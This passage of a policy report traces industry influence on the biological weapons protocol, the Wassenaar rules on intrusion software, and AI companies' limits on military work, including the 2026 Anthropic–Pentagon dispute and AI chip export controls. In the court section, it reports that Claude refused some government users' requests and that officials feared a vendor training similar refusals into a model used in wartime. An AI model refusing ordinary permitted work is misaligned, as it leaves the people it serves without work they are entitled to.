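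In July 1998 PhRMA and two other trade groups asked the administration to withdraw an American discussion paper on visits to clarify declarations. Seachrist, a reporter for BioWorld, wrote that companies could not guarantee how many fermentation tanks they had on a given day, so an innocent mistake in a declaration might bring inspectors and suspicion. They also saw little value in visits scheduled in advance, since a guilty plant could flush its equipment with bleach. The administration did not reply for six weeks and then put the paper forward anyway, so the industry did not control American policy.

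In 2000 drug industry representatives and members of the Federation of American Scientists, which wanted a strong protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, wrote a joint paper, *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, 2000). The two groups still disagreed about inspection visits made without an accusation, but they agreed that American law should guarantee that site managers, rather than officials, would decide what inspectors could see. Companies would also approve declarations about their own plants and comment on proposed inspectors. The paper suggested that such a law would increase the industry's support for the protocol.

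### Why the United States rejected the protocol

On 25 July 2001 Ambassador Donald Mahley told the negotiators that the United States could not accept the draft protocol and that no changes would make it acceptable. In the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), he argued that the protocol would not catch or deter cheats, because thousands or tens of thousands of American sites could be relevant and inspectors could visit only a few. He also said that it could expose weaknesses in biodefence, the research and equipment that protect people against biological attack, and that some countries wanted to use it to dismantle export controls. He listed commercial secrets among the risks, usually alongside national security secrets.

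The strongest argument for blaming the companies is that their demands helped weaken the protocol. Rosenberg's article *Allergic Reaction*, written shortly before the rejection, points out that the United States had insisted on banning sampling during visits and letting the host country control access. Both changes suited the drug companies. American officials then complained that the text was too weak.

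Rosenberg, who had contributed to the joint paper with the drug industry, nevertheless blamed the government, arguing that officials had encouraged companies to object and then used their objections to hide the government's own concerns. Industry groups took no public position on the final text. European drug companies, often part of the same multinationals, had cooperated with governments that supported the protocol. Mahley himself had told Congress in September 2000 that he was confident of protecting confidential information in biology as well as in chemistry. Rosenberg was campaigning for the protocol, but these facts do not depend on her opinion.

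The government also had its own reasons. Tucker reports that the Defense and Energy Departments, as well as Commerce, had wanted less intrusive inspections, and the looser rules would have protected both secret military work and companies. American negotiators had demanded exemptions for biodefence sites, which had nothing to do with drug sales. If commercial secrets had been the main problem, Washington could have asked to remove the visits and kept the two measures that PhRMA accepted. The drug companies' objections explain part of the draft's weakness, but probably not the decision to abandon it.

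Other governments might have blocked an agreement even if the United States had not rejected it. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Modest Progress* reports that hard-line members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, were no keener on a protocol than the United States was.

### Comparing the two treaties

| | Chemical treaty | Biological protocol |
|---|---|---|
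| Market incentive | Members had to restrict trade with outsiders | The draft had only guidelines on exports |
| Reputation | Support helped companies to leave Vietnam behind | Companies feared a false accusation |
| Telling permitted from forbidden work | Weapons need tons of material and recognisable plants | A few kilograms and a small fermenter may be enough |
| Confidentiality | Companies can often hide the secret part of a process | The organism itself may be the secret |

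The last two rows reflect differences between the industries. Roger Majak of the Commerce Department told Congress in 2000 that a chemical company's secrets often lie in one catalyst or production step, which it can keep from inspectors fairly easily. But a sample of a valuable microbe could let a competitor grow its own supply. Inspectors can compare what goes into a chemical plant with what comes out, but this does not work with organisms that multiply. The same microbe can also be used to make a vaccine or a weapon, and a modern plant can sterilise its equipment within hours.

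Some industry experts disagreed with PhRMA and thought inspectors could tell the difference. In the BWPP's *Civil society preparations for the 7th BWC Review Conference 2011* (2011), Amy Smithson described the views of senior scientists with long experience in American drug companies. They expected inspectors to do well at spotting inconsistencies in seven of 14 areas of a plant's work, and badly in only one. They also accepted sampling under careful rules, and gave the 2001 draft a "D" because they found its inspections too weak. Their method still needed a field trial.

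Concern for their reputation did not have to turn drug companies against the biological protocol either. Majak thought they would benefit from inspections that confirmed they had nothing to do with weapons, especially after a suspicious outbreak of disease. But drug companies mostly saw a risk to their good reputation, whereas chemical companies already had a bad one to repair.

The two cases suggest that companies will support a binding agreement when staying outside it costs them more than obeying it, and when inspectors can check compliance without learning trade secrets. The chemical treaty met both conditions, but the drug companies thought the biological protocol met neither. American software firms faced a similar problem with the 1998 Wassenaar rule on encryption, which did not penalize countries that applied it loosely.

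Government policy also differed between the two treaties, which makes the companies' effect harder to measure. Presidents Reagan and George H. W. Bush had promoted the chemical treaty for years, while George W. Bush's administration doubted the value of the biological protocol from the start. But when that administration considered rejecting the protocol, no industry warned it of lost exports the way chemical companies had warned the Senate in 1997.

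Neither industry was defending a weapons business in the 1990s, so the two cases show little about companies that sell what an agreement would ban. The nearest example is from the 1920s, when chemical companies that had made poison gas helped defeat the Geneva Protocol in the US Senate. The United States did not ratify it until 1975.

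## The Wassenaar rule on intrusion software, 2013 to 2021

Spyware is software installed on someone's phone or computer without their knowledge to monitor and sometimes control the device. In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to restrict exports of the tools behind it. The wording also covered tools that security specialists use to find and repair weaknesses. Computer security companies and makers of ordinary software opposed the rule most strongly. Under this pressure, the US government dropped its own version of the rule and then reopened negotiations on the international text.

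### Spyware and the Arab Spring

After the Arab uprisings of 2011, journalists reported that Western companies had sold surveillance tools to governments accused of serious human rights abuses. Korzak names Gamma International, Amesys and Hacking Team. Campaigners called for export restrictions. In 2012 the Wassenaar members added equipment for intercepting mobile phones, including devices that imitate a phone mast, to their export control list. In December 2013 they added two more items, which IFEX, a network of free-expression groups, traced to separate French and British proposals.

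One of the new entries covered systems for monitoring internet traffic. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019) point out in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* that it was narrow. It applied only to systems that worked on a national-scale network, analysed and indexed the content of traffic, could search by details such as a name or email address, and could map a person's contacts. Few companies objected to it.

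Britain proposed controls on "Advanced Persistent Threat Software", its term for programs that break into a computer and stay there unnoticed. The proposal became the entry on intrusion software, which caused nearly all the later trouble.

### What the text controlled

The text defined intrusion software as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protections. The software also had to extract or change data, or alter a program's normal execution so that it ran instructions from outside.

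Members controlled the systems and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, but not intrusion software itself. In a typical spyware product, the console that a police officer used to install the hidden program on the victim's phone and send it commands needed an export licence, but the program did not. Members apparently left intrusion software uncontrolled so that researchers could keep exchanging samples of hostile code. However, another entry controlled the "technology" for developing intrusion software. In export law "technology" means know-how, so the entry covered much of what researchers tell each other.

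Defenders need the same techniques as attackers. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability, a flaw that weakens a program's security. In a penetration test, a company pays specialists to attack its own network, using software that produces exploits, delivers them and then controls the computers they open up. A spyware console does much the same. The main difference is that the owner of the computers has agreed to the test, but the 2013 text took no account of consent.

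The academic paper *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of "Intrusion Software" and "Controlled Items" Put Security Research … At Risk* (Bratus, Locasto and Shubina, 2014) gave less obvious examples. One was Detours, a Microsoft library that lets developers alter running programs and is used by both debugging tools and malware. Another was the repair of a server without switching it off. The engineer must first find where the software sits in memory, and many computers shuffle those locations as a protection, so the repair tool has to "defeat" a countermeasure. Researchers were also building programs that wrote exploits automatically, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is dangerous and shows developers what to fix first.

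The text exempted some whole products, including debuggers, copy-protection software and programs for tracking lost equipment, but not the components engineers use to build new tools. Ruohonen and Kimppa take the copy-protection exemption as a sign that the drafters had listened to at least some commercial interests.

The definition of intrusion software covered only software designed to evade or defeat protections, so Bratus and colleagues overstated their case when they argued that, in the long run, all innovative software is intrusion software. The campaign group Access Now compared both 2013 entries with the technical documents of existing products and judged the entries narrowly tailored. The rule's scope depended largely on how broadly officials read "specially designed".

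### The American proposal of 2015

American officials read the 2013 controls broadly. On 20 May 2015 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published a draft regulation in the Federal Register. *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) expressly covered penetration testing products and "proprietary research" on vulnerabilities. Exporters would need a licence for every country except Canada, with almost no exceptions. Officials would normally refuse licences for products that supported rootkits, which hide an intruder's presence, or zero-day exploits, which use flaws the manufacturer does not yet know about. They could also demand source code.

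The encryption rules already covered many penetration testing products, but companies exported them under a standing exception that they would now lose. The Bureau admitted that it did not know how the rule would affect businesses and asked them for estimates. It also argued that adopting Wassenaar changes put American companies on equal terms with competitors in other member states.

Almost 300 comments arrived, most of them hostile. The objectors had different things at stake.

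Large software companies wanted to keep receiving reports of flaws. Google had paid researchers in over 30 countries more than $4 million for such reports. Martin and Willis (2015), writing for Google, expected the company to need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands, to cover emails, bug-tracking systems and even some conversations between its own engineers in different countries. The Bureau had promised not to control information about a vulnerability and its causes, but Google thought the rule would sometimes cover it. Iain Mulholland of the software company VMware told Congress that more than half of the outside reports VMware received in 2015 came from Wassenaar countries. According to HSToday, he said most of the senders would have needed an export licence.

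Companies like Google and VMware benefit from cheap bug reports, but so do their customers, since attackers can keep using a flaw that nobody reports. Perversely, under the proposal a researcher might have needed a licence to send attack code privately to the manufacturer, but would not have needed one to post it for anyone to use, because American rules exempted published information.

Security firms sold products that the rule would control, and by July 2015 Synack, FireEye and others had formed a coalition against it. Symantec told Congress that the changes "would severely damage our ability to innovate", according to Nextgov's *Wassenaar Arrangement could get a redo over cyber* (2016). These firms stood to lose sales, so their forecasts deserve the same caution as the software industry's loss estimates in the 1990s.

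Independent researchers had no export lawyers. Google had a team of them and still complained that the controls were too complex and confusing. Bratus and colleagues had warned that controls would favour those who could afford to comply. Grant Wilcox, a student at the University of Northumbria in Britain, gave the Wassenaar rules as one reason for not publishing exploits from his dissertation (Threatpost's *UK Student’s Research a Wassenaar Casualty* (2015)). The rules probably did not forbid publication, because the lists exempt software in the public domain, but his uncertainty helped deter him.

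Spyware sellers were the intended target, but licensing threatened them less than the others. They sold a few expensive systems to governments, so applying for a licence for each sale was a small burden. A commentator on the Dailydave security mailing list claimed in *The old speak* that Hacking Team complied fully with the Wassenaar rules. A licence could also serve as a sign of official approval. In 2019 Novalpina Capital, then an owner of the Israeli spyware firm NSO Group, claimed that NSO had export licences from Bulgaria and Cyprus, but both governments denied it.

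Campaign groups, which had almost all opposed encryption controls in the 1990s, were split too. Human rights groups had helped to bring about the 2013 listing, while the Electronic Frontier Foundation sided with the security industry. A joint report by three groups from Germany, Britain and the United States supported targeted controls but warned that broad ones could do more harm than good, as the encryption rules had (Digitale Gesellschaft, 2014).

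The Commerce Department withdrew the proposal in July 2015, the month the comment period closed. At a congressional hearing in January 2016, all eight witnesses from government and industry agreed that the proposal needed significant changes, according to the trade body CompTIA's *Industry continues push for major overhaul of proposed rule*. One witness, Phyllis Schneck of the Department of Homeland Security, said the rule conflicted with the government's work on cybersecurity. Her department had no products to sell, so her testimony is better evidence of a defect in the rule than the companies' complaints.

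### The renegotiation and the 2021 rule

Google had argued that only the Wassenaar members could fix the rule's wording. A milder American regulation would have left the broad wording on the international list and in other members' laws, so American negotiators asked for changes in 2016 and 2017. They tried to remove the concept of intrusion software altogether, but it stayed on the list. Removing it would have gone well beyond the researchers' complaints and also lifted controls on spyware consoles.

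The members published three main changes in December 2017, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) sets out:

- The entries for equipment and software now covered "command and control" of intrusion software, a narrower phrase than "operation" or "communication".
- Know-how became free when people exchanged it to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident.
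- Products limited to basic software updates became free.

Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure who had worked to improve the rules, announced the second change in a newspaper article. Virus Bulletin welcomed the change in *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017). The members did not expressly exempt penetration testing tools or exploits. In *Export Controls and Spyware*, a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Bromley and Maletta (2025) find signs that some governments still license exports of the more advanced ones.

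The United States put the amended controls into its own law in October 2021, with a new exception that lets companies export the listed items to most countries without a licence. The exception does not cover many foreign governments, or private customers in a smaller group of countries, though there are allowances for responding to cyber incidents. It also does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the product on a computer without the owner's authorisation. This condition, which was not in the 2013 text, rules out spyware sellers but not penetration testers.

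| Export from the United States | 2015 proposal | 2021 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Private report of a flaw to a foreign manufacturer | Disputed | Free |
| Penetration testing tool for a German bank | Licence required | Free under the exception |
| Spyware console for a foreign government | Licence required, refusal likely if it supports zero-day exploits | Licence required |

The table leaves out exports to Canada. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected the new rule to affect little trade. In 2020 American companies had made 980 shipments, worth $39.1 million, under the existing entries that the rule amended. Only 120 of them, worth $1.9 million, would have needed a licence. The Bureau's *Information Security Controls* (2022) records twelve comments, against almost 300 in 2015. The rule took effect on 7 March 2022, more than eight years after the Wassenaar decision.

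### Europe's different course

The EU added the 2013 entries to its own list relatively quickly, so for several years European companies needed licences under entries that American law did not yet contain. This was the reverse of the encryption dispute. Korzak attributes the EU's readiness partly to embarrassment, because many surveillance companies were European and some had been involved in the scandals.

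When the EU reformed its export law, the European Commission proposed controls on biometric tools such as facial recognition, but European companies and some member states opposed them. The regulation adopted in 2021 defines cyber-surveillance items as those designed for the covert surveillance of people. It lets governments require licences for unlisted items that a buyer may use for repression, but they have rarely done so. By October 2024, only five member states automatically required such licences for any unlisted items, and Bromley and Maletta knew of no case in which a government had told a particular exporter to apply for one.

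The listed items faced more scrutiny. In 2017 EU governments granted 16 licences for intrusion software tools and refused 13, about 45 per cent of the cases they decided. American officials had refused about 1 per cent of encryption applications in 1999. The European numbers are small, and some of the products may have been penetration testing tools, but governments were blocking sales of the kind that had led to the rule.

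### What company pressure changed, and what it did not

The companies and researchers improved the text. The 2013 wording could have discouraged people from reporting flaws, and the 2017 exemptions reduced that danger while keeping export controls on spyware consoles. But Korzak finds that the American dispute overshadowed human rights concerns in the United States for several years and delayed work within the Wassenaar Arrangement. The direct effect on spyware sales was probably smaller, because few sellers were American. Of the 43 spyware makers that Bromley and Maletta identified in 2025, one was in the United States.

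The 2021 rule also gave human rights less prominence than the 2015 draft had. The draft controlled these products partly for "regional stability", under which officials would have weighed human rights. The final rule listed only national security and anti-terrorism as reasons for control. The practical loss was small, because a separate change in 2020 had already let officials consider human rights in any licence application.

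Other weaknesses in the controls had little to do with American lobbying. Eleven of the 43 spyware makers were in Israel, which is not a Wassenaar member. Israeli law follows the Wassenaar list "as periodically updated", according to Privacy International's *A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement*, but Korzak finds that Israel's controls on intrusion software are looser than those agreed in 2013. Seven more makers were in China, Cyprus, North Macedonia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which are also not members. All of these countries except China have copied the lists into national law, so their licensing decisions matter more than whether they are members.

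Members do not always license exports strictly. Greece belongs to both the EU and the Wassenaar Arrangement, yet its government admitted licensing the firm Intellexa to export Predator spyware to Madagascar. Moving spyware from one EU country to another needs no EU export licence. Some suppliers also appear to sell tools that fall just outside the technical definitions. In 2019 the members added equipment for extracting data from phones and computers to the control list. At least 15 EU companies make this equipment, but EU governments reported only two licence cases for it in 2021 and 2022 combined.

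In November 2021, two weeks after publishing its new rule, the Commerce Department put NSO Group and another Israeli firm, Candiru, on its list of restricted customers, which meant suppliers needed a licence to send them American products. The department based this decision on evidence of what the companies' tools had done, so it did not need a definition of intrusion software that might also cover penetration testers. Large technology companies also sued the same firms. In December 2024 an American judge found NSO liable for hacking 1,400 devices through WhatsApp, which Meta owns.

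## AI companies' limits on military work, 2018 to 2026

Several AI companies have restricted what their own government may do with their products, usually in published principles or in the usage policies that customers must accept. Google adopted the best-known limits in 2018 after a staff protest. By February 2025, Google, OpenAI and Meta had loosened their rules. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to drop its last two limits, and in 2026 the US government tried to cut it off from federal agencies and military contractors.

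### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used machine learning to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. Google helped build the software. When its employees learned about the project in early 2018, about 4,000 of them signed a letter asking the company to stay out of "the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract, which ran until 2019.

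Within a week, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published principles for the company's work. Google would not build weapons, other technology whose principal purpose was to injure people, or surveillance tools that violated international norms. It would still work with the armed forces on cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. The pledge might not have ruled out Maven, which Google had described as non-offensive.

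In October 2018 Google also dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, but it admitted that it lacked some of the required security approvals, so it may have given up less by following its principles than it appeared to.

The protest changed Google's policy, but Maven continued without Google. Palantir, a data analysis company that had always sought military work, took over a large part of it, and by 2025 the Pentagon had raised the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract to about $1.3 billion.

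### Three companies loosen their rules

OpenAI's usage policy originally banned both weapons development and "military and warfare" uses. In January 2024 the company deleted the second ban but kept a rule against using its products to develop weapons or harm people. It said the old wording had also blocked useful national security work, such as a cybersecurity project with a Pentagon research agency. By December it had agreed to work with the weapons maker Anduril on defences against drones.

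Meta publishes its Llama models for anyone to download, under a licence that banned military use. In November 2024, a few days after reports that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted a Llama model for military purposes, Meta made an exception for US defence agencies and their contractors. Meta could not take back a model that people had already downloaded, so its ban had mostly restrained American contractors that took care to comply with the licence. US export limits on encryption in the 1990s similarly restrained companies that obeyed the law.

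Google removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. Its executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments sharing their values should work together on national security. In its new principles, Google promised human oversight and respect for international law but no longer listed uses it would refuse. Staff had also lost influence since 2018. In April 2024, Google dismissed about 50 people, by the organisers' count, over protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

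### The Pentagon contracts of 2025

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon's AI office gave OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports on records of the four companies' military work that The Intercept had to sue to obtain.

These contracts were small compared with the companies' civilian business. The revenue figures in the table come from the companies, and the value of Maven to Google comes from leaked emails. Anthropic's contract ran for two years, so the table shows half its maximum value as the annual figure.

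| Company | Government income | Total revenue | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Maven in 2018 | $15 million | $136.8 billion | 0.01% |
| Google, Maven at the level it hoped for | $250 million a year | $136.8 billion | 0.2% |
| Anthropic, Pentagon contract | Up to $100 million a year | $14 billion a year (February 2026) | 0.7% |
| Palantir, all government customers, 2024 | $1.57 billion | $2.87 billion | 55% |

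The Anthropic row leaves out what the company earned from defence contractors that built Claude into their own products. Even so, unlike Palantir, Anthropic or Google could give up a Pentagon contract with little loss of income. Since the direct income was so small, the AI companies probably also wanted other things from the contracts, including good relations with the government that regulates them.

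### What Anthropic would not agree to

According to the agreed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. From March 2025 they had a special version, Claude Gov, which they could use to analyse foreign intelligence and mount cyberattacks. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

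Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these two limits after it delivered Claude Gov. It could not see what the Pentagon typed, change the model or switch it off.

In autumn 2025 the Department of War, the Trump administration's new name for the Defense Department, wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI portal for staff. The department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 the secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put a similar clause into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

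Hegseth made the government's main argument when he wrote that the president and the American people would determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Congress and the courts decide what the military may lawfully do, and voters can replace the officials who give its orders but not a supplier's executives. Those executives can also change their minds, as Google's had.

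Officials also argued that commanders need to know in advance whether their software will work. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had suggested at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon call the company in real time to ask for exceptions. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Department that the company had no objection to that use. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a group close to the administration, blamed the uncertainty on a vendor's control over lawful military uses (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*).

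Anthropic gave a different reason for each limit. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but argued that current AI was too unreliable to power them and would endanger soldiers and civilians. He had offered to work with the Department on making AI more reliable, but the Department had not accepted. He also argued that surveillance law was out of date. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can now combine these scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

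The weapons argument rests on what Anthropic's engineers know about their own product, and most people would want a manufacturer to give that warning. The surveillance argument is more vulnerable to the government's objection, because Anthropic conceded that some of this surveillance may be legal and wanted to forbid it anyway. Anthropic would not have overruled anyone in either case as long as the Pentagon could buy from another company, and Hegseth told Amodei that it had many other vendors. Anthropic's lawyer later argued to the appeals court that the government could simply not buy Claude if it was unsuitable, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

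The phrase "all lawful uses" restrains the Pentagon less on weapons than on surveillance, which Congress and the courts limit. The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive that the department can rewrite at any time. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not ban such weapons.

### The ultimatum and the designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise he would either name Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to force it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, saying the threats were contradictory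 because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it.

Officials had already made clear that they wanted to do more than change suppliers. One told Axios that the Pentagon would make Anthropic "pay a price for forcing our hand like this", Scientific American reported.

On the afternoon of 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have stopped an aircraft manufacturer from using Claude for payroll. The formal designation followed on 3 March, under two laws. Amodei replied in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that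 the designation could cover only the use of Claude in work done directly for the Department. He promised to keep supplying the armed forces at nominal cost during the changeover.

The Department had never before applied the label to an American company, according to Amodei. Anthropic estimated in court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If that means at least $2 billion, the potential loss was at least 20 times the Pentagon contract's maximum annual value. Anthropic was seeking an injunction when it made the estimate, which assumed that the wider ban on contractors would stand.

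### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in both California and Washington because challenges under each law had to be filed in a different court. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon.

| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law used | A 2010 law on defence purchasing | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
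| Who must pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Reason for the designation, as the court saw it | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Result | Unlawful | Lawful |

Both laws concern the danger that someone will sabotage or tamper with government systems, but one refers to "any person" and the other to an adversary. Part of the disagreement comes from this wording, since it is easier to show that an American supplier is "any person" than that it is an adversary.

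The judges also interpreted the facts differently. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas stressed that Anthropic trains limits into Claude, and that Claude had more than once refused government users' requests. In his view, the Department could reasonably fear that the company would train similar limits into a model it needed in wartime. Lin found that the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which the government's briefs raised repeatedly, came from the ordinary commercial version, and that Anthropic had dealt with the problem promptly. Government lawyers also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model.

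The appeals court has a reasonable argument about future models. Officials can test a new version before they use it, though no test covers every order a model might receive in a war. But the same worry applies to every supplier, since all AI companies train their models to refuse some requests.

Lin's stronger evidence concerns the Pentagon's motives. On 4 March, two days after describing Anthropic as a hostile company and an unacceptable threat, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a new contract. In April the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. Officials who expected sabotage would be unlikely to negotiate a new contract or use the company's models.

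The courts also split on free speech. Katsas reasoned that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding without losing government business, so its speech could not have caused the designation. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints this passage. Lin used almost the same reasoning to reach the opposite result, finding that the two usage limits alone could not have caused the designation because they had been in place for two years while the Pentagon praised Claude.

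Hegseth's deadline supports Katsas's view, because Hegseth tied the threat to the contract term three days before he acted. But in his memorandum justifying the designation, Michael listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the things that raised the risk. The Pentagon probably acted because of the refusal, and the publicity may be part of the reason it went so far.

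Judge Karen Henderson dissented in Washington. She concluded that the 2018 law did not authorise the designation, so she did not need to decide the free speech question.

As of early December 2026, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work. Lin's ruling blocks the wider measures, including Trump's order to all agencies and the ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear its case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the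 full court had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

### What the other companies accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day Hegseth announced the designation. In *Our agreement with The Department of War*, the company reported that the deal covered classified systems and that it had asked the Department to offer the same terms to all AI companies.

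OpenAI presented the agreement as having limits much like Anthropic's. But unlike Anthropic's limits, the parts of the contract that OpenAI published allowed the Pentagon to use its models for all lawful purposes.

| Use | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Banned if fully autonomous | No independent control of such weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
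| Surveillance of Americans | Banned on a mass scale | At first, only as existing law allows. After revision, no intentional domestic surveillance |

OpenAI's weapons clause mostly repeats duties the Pentagon already had. If the Pentagon relaxed its own policy on human control, the contractual limit would relax too. OpenAI relied more on practical safeguards, such as running the models on its own cloud service with its own safety filters and security-cleared staff, which would give it some ability to notice misuse. Anthropic's terms were stricter, but the company could not see how the Pentagon used its model.

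OpenAI responded to public criticism within days by adding an explicit ban on intentional surveillance of Americans to its Pentagon deal. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had rushed the deal. Because the ban covers only "intentional" surveillance, it could still allow the use of data on Americans that the Pentagon collects while watching someone else.

Less is known about the other companies' terms. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil on 31 August. The Department had refused to put Claude on that portal without the "all lawful uses" clause, and Hegseth had ordered similar wording for every AI contract, so Google and xAI have probably accepted some version of the clause.

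### Can a seller's limits become a norm?

The Pentagon replaced Anthropic fairly quickly. In September it was set to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Anthropic's refusal still had some effect, because the Pentagon needed months to remove Claude.

Limits can hold without a law if enough suppliers share them. OpenAI's revised surveillance clause came close to Anthropic's position, which suggests that one company's refusal can raise what the public expects of the next. But the Pentagon's standard clause sets the same minimum for every supplier, so a company that wants stricter terms has to give up the business.

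Sellers also struggle to enforce their terms. In 2025 Microsoft learned from newspaper reports that an Israeli military intelligence unit was using its cloud service to store recordings of Palestinians' telephone calls. Microsoft's terms forbade mass surveillance of civilians, and it cut off some of the unit's services. The unit reportedly planned to move the data to another provider. Microsoft could cut off access because it was still running the service. A seller could not have done the same with a downloaded Llama model or a copy of Claude on a classified network.

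A government can punish a refusal in ways that an ordinary customer cannot. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation, and at least one partner switched to a rival's model for a Food and Drug Administration contract. Governments also regulate the companies they buy from. The Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war* reports that in June 2026, in a dispute over a different subject, officials used export-control powers to make Anthropic block access to two of its newest models.

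The harsh penalty alarmed companies that had no dispute with the Pentagon. Four technology trade groups supported Anthropic in TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026). One was the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which had joined the campaign against encryption controls in 1998. Its members could fear similar treatment without sharing Anthropic's views on weapons. After the appeals ruling, 17 former officials from both parties warned that the decision would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*, 2026). These groups were defending a supplier's right to refuse, which is narrower than a rule about how armies should use AI.

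Reputation gives companies some reason to keep their limits. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store the day after the designation, and government lawyers pointed out in court that Anthropic's valuation had since risen. Lin replied that her injunction had been protecting the company. By Amodei's account, Anthropic had also given up several hundred million dollars, more than its Pentagon contract was worth, when it stopped selling to firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. The company was therefore willing to lose money over limits the government favored as well as those it opposed.

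Employees have also pushed for limits on military work. AI researchers are scarce and can easily find other jobs, which gave Google's protesters much of their influence in 2018. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the California case in 2026, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed another in Washington. They signed as individuals while their employers were supplying the Pentagon.

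## Export controls on AI chips and models, 2022 to 2026

While Anthropic and the Pentagon argued over how the American military could use AI, the Commerce Department was controlling foreign access to it. The department began restricting exports of the chips that run AI models in October 2022, and in June 2026 it briefly extended the controls to two finished models. Unlike most software firms in the 1990s, the affected companies disagreed about the controls. Nvidia, which sells most of the world's AI chips, wanted to keep selling to China, while some of its largest customers asked Congress to restrict those sales.

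### Chips designed to fit the limits

Developers train AI models on thousands of chips at once, so the chips have to calculate and exchange data quickly. The October 2022 rule set a limit on each of these speeds and required a licence to send China any chip that exceeded both limits. Officials measure computing speed as total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the figures it works with. The TPP limit was 4,800.

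The 2022 US rules required a licence only for chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and connection speed, so Nvidia made the H800, a version of its H100 chip with slower connections but the same computing speed. Chinese companies could buy it for about seven months. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the connection limit and extended the controls to many chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,400 or more. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368. It was more useful than that score suggests because its memory was faster than the H100's, which helps a trained model respond to users.

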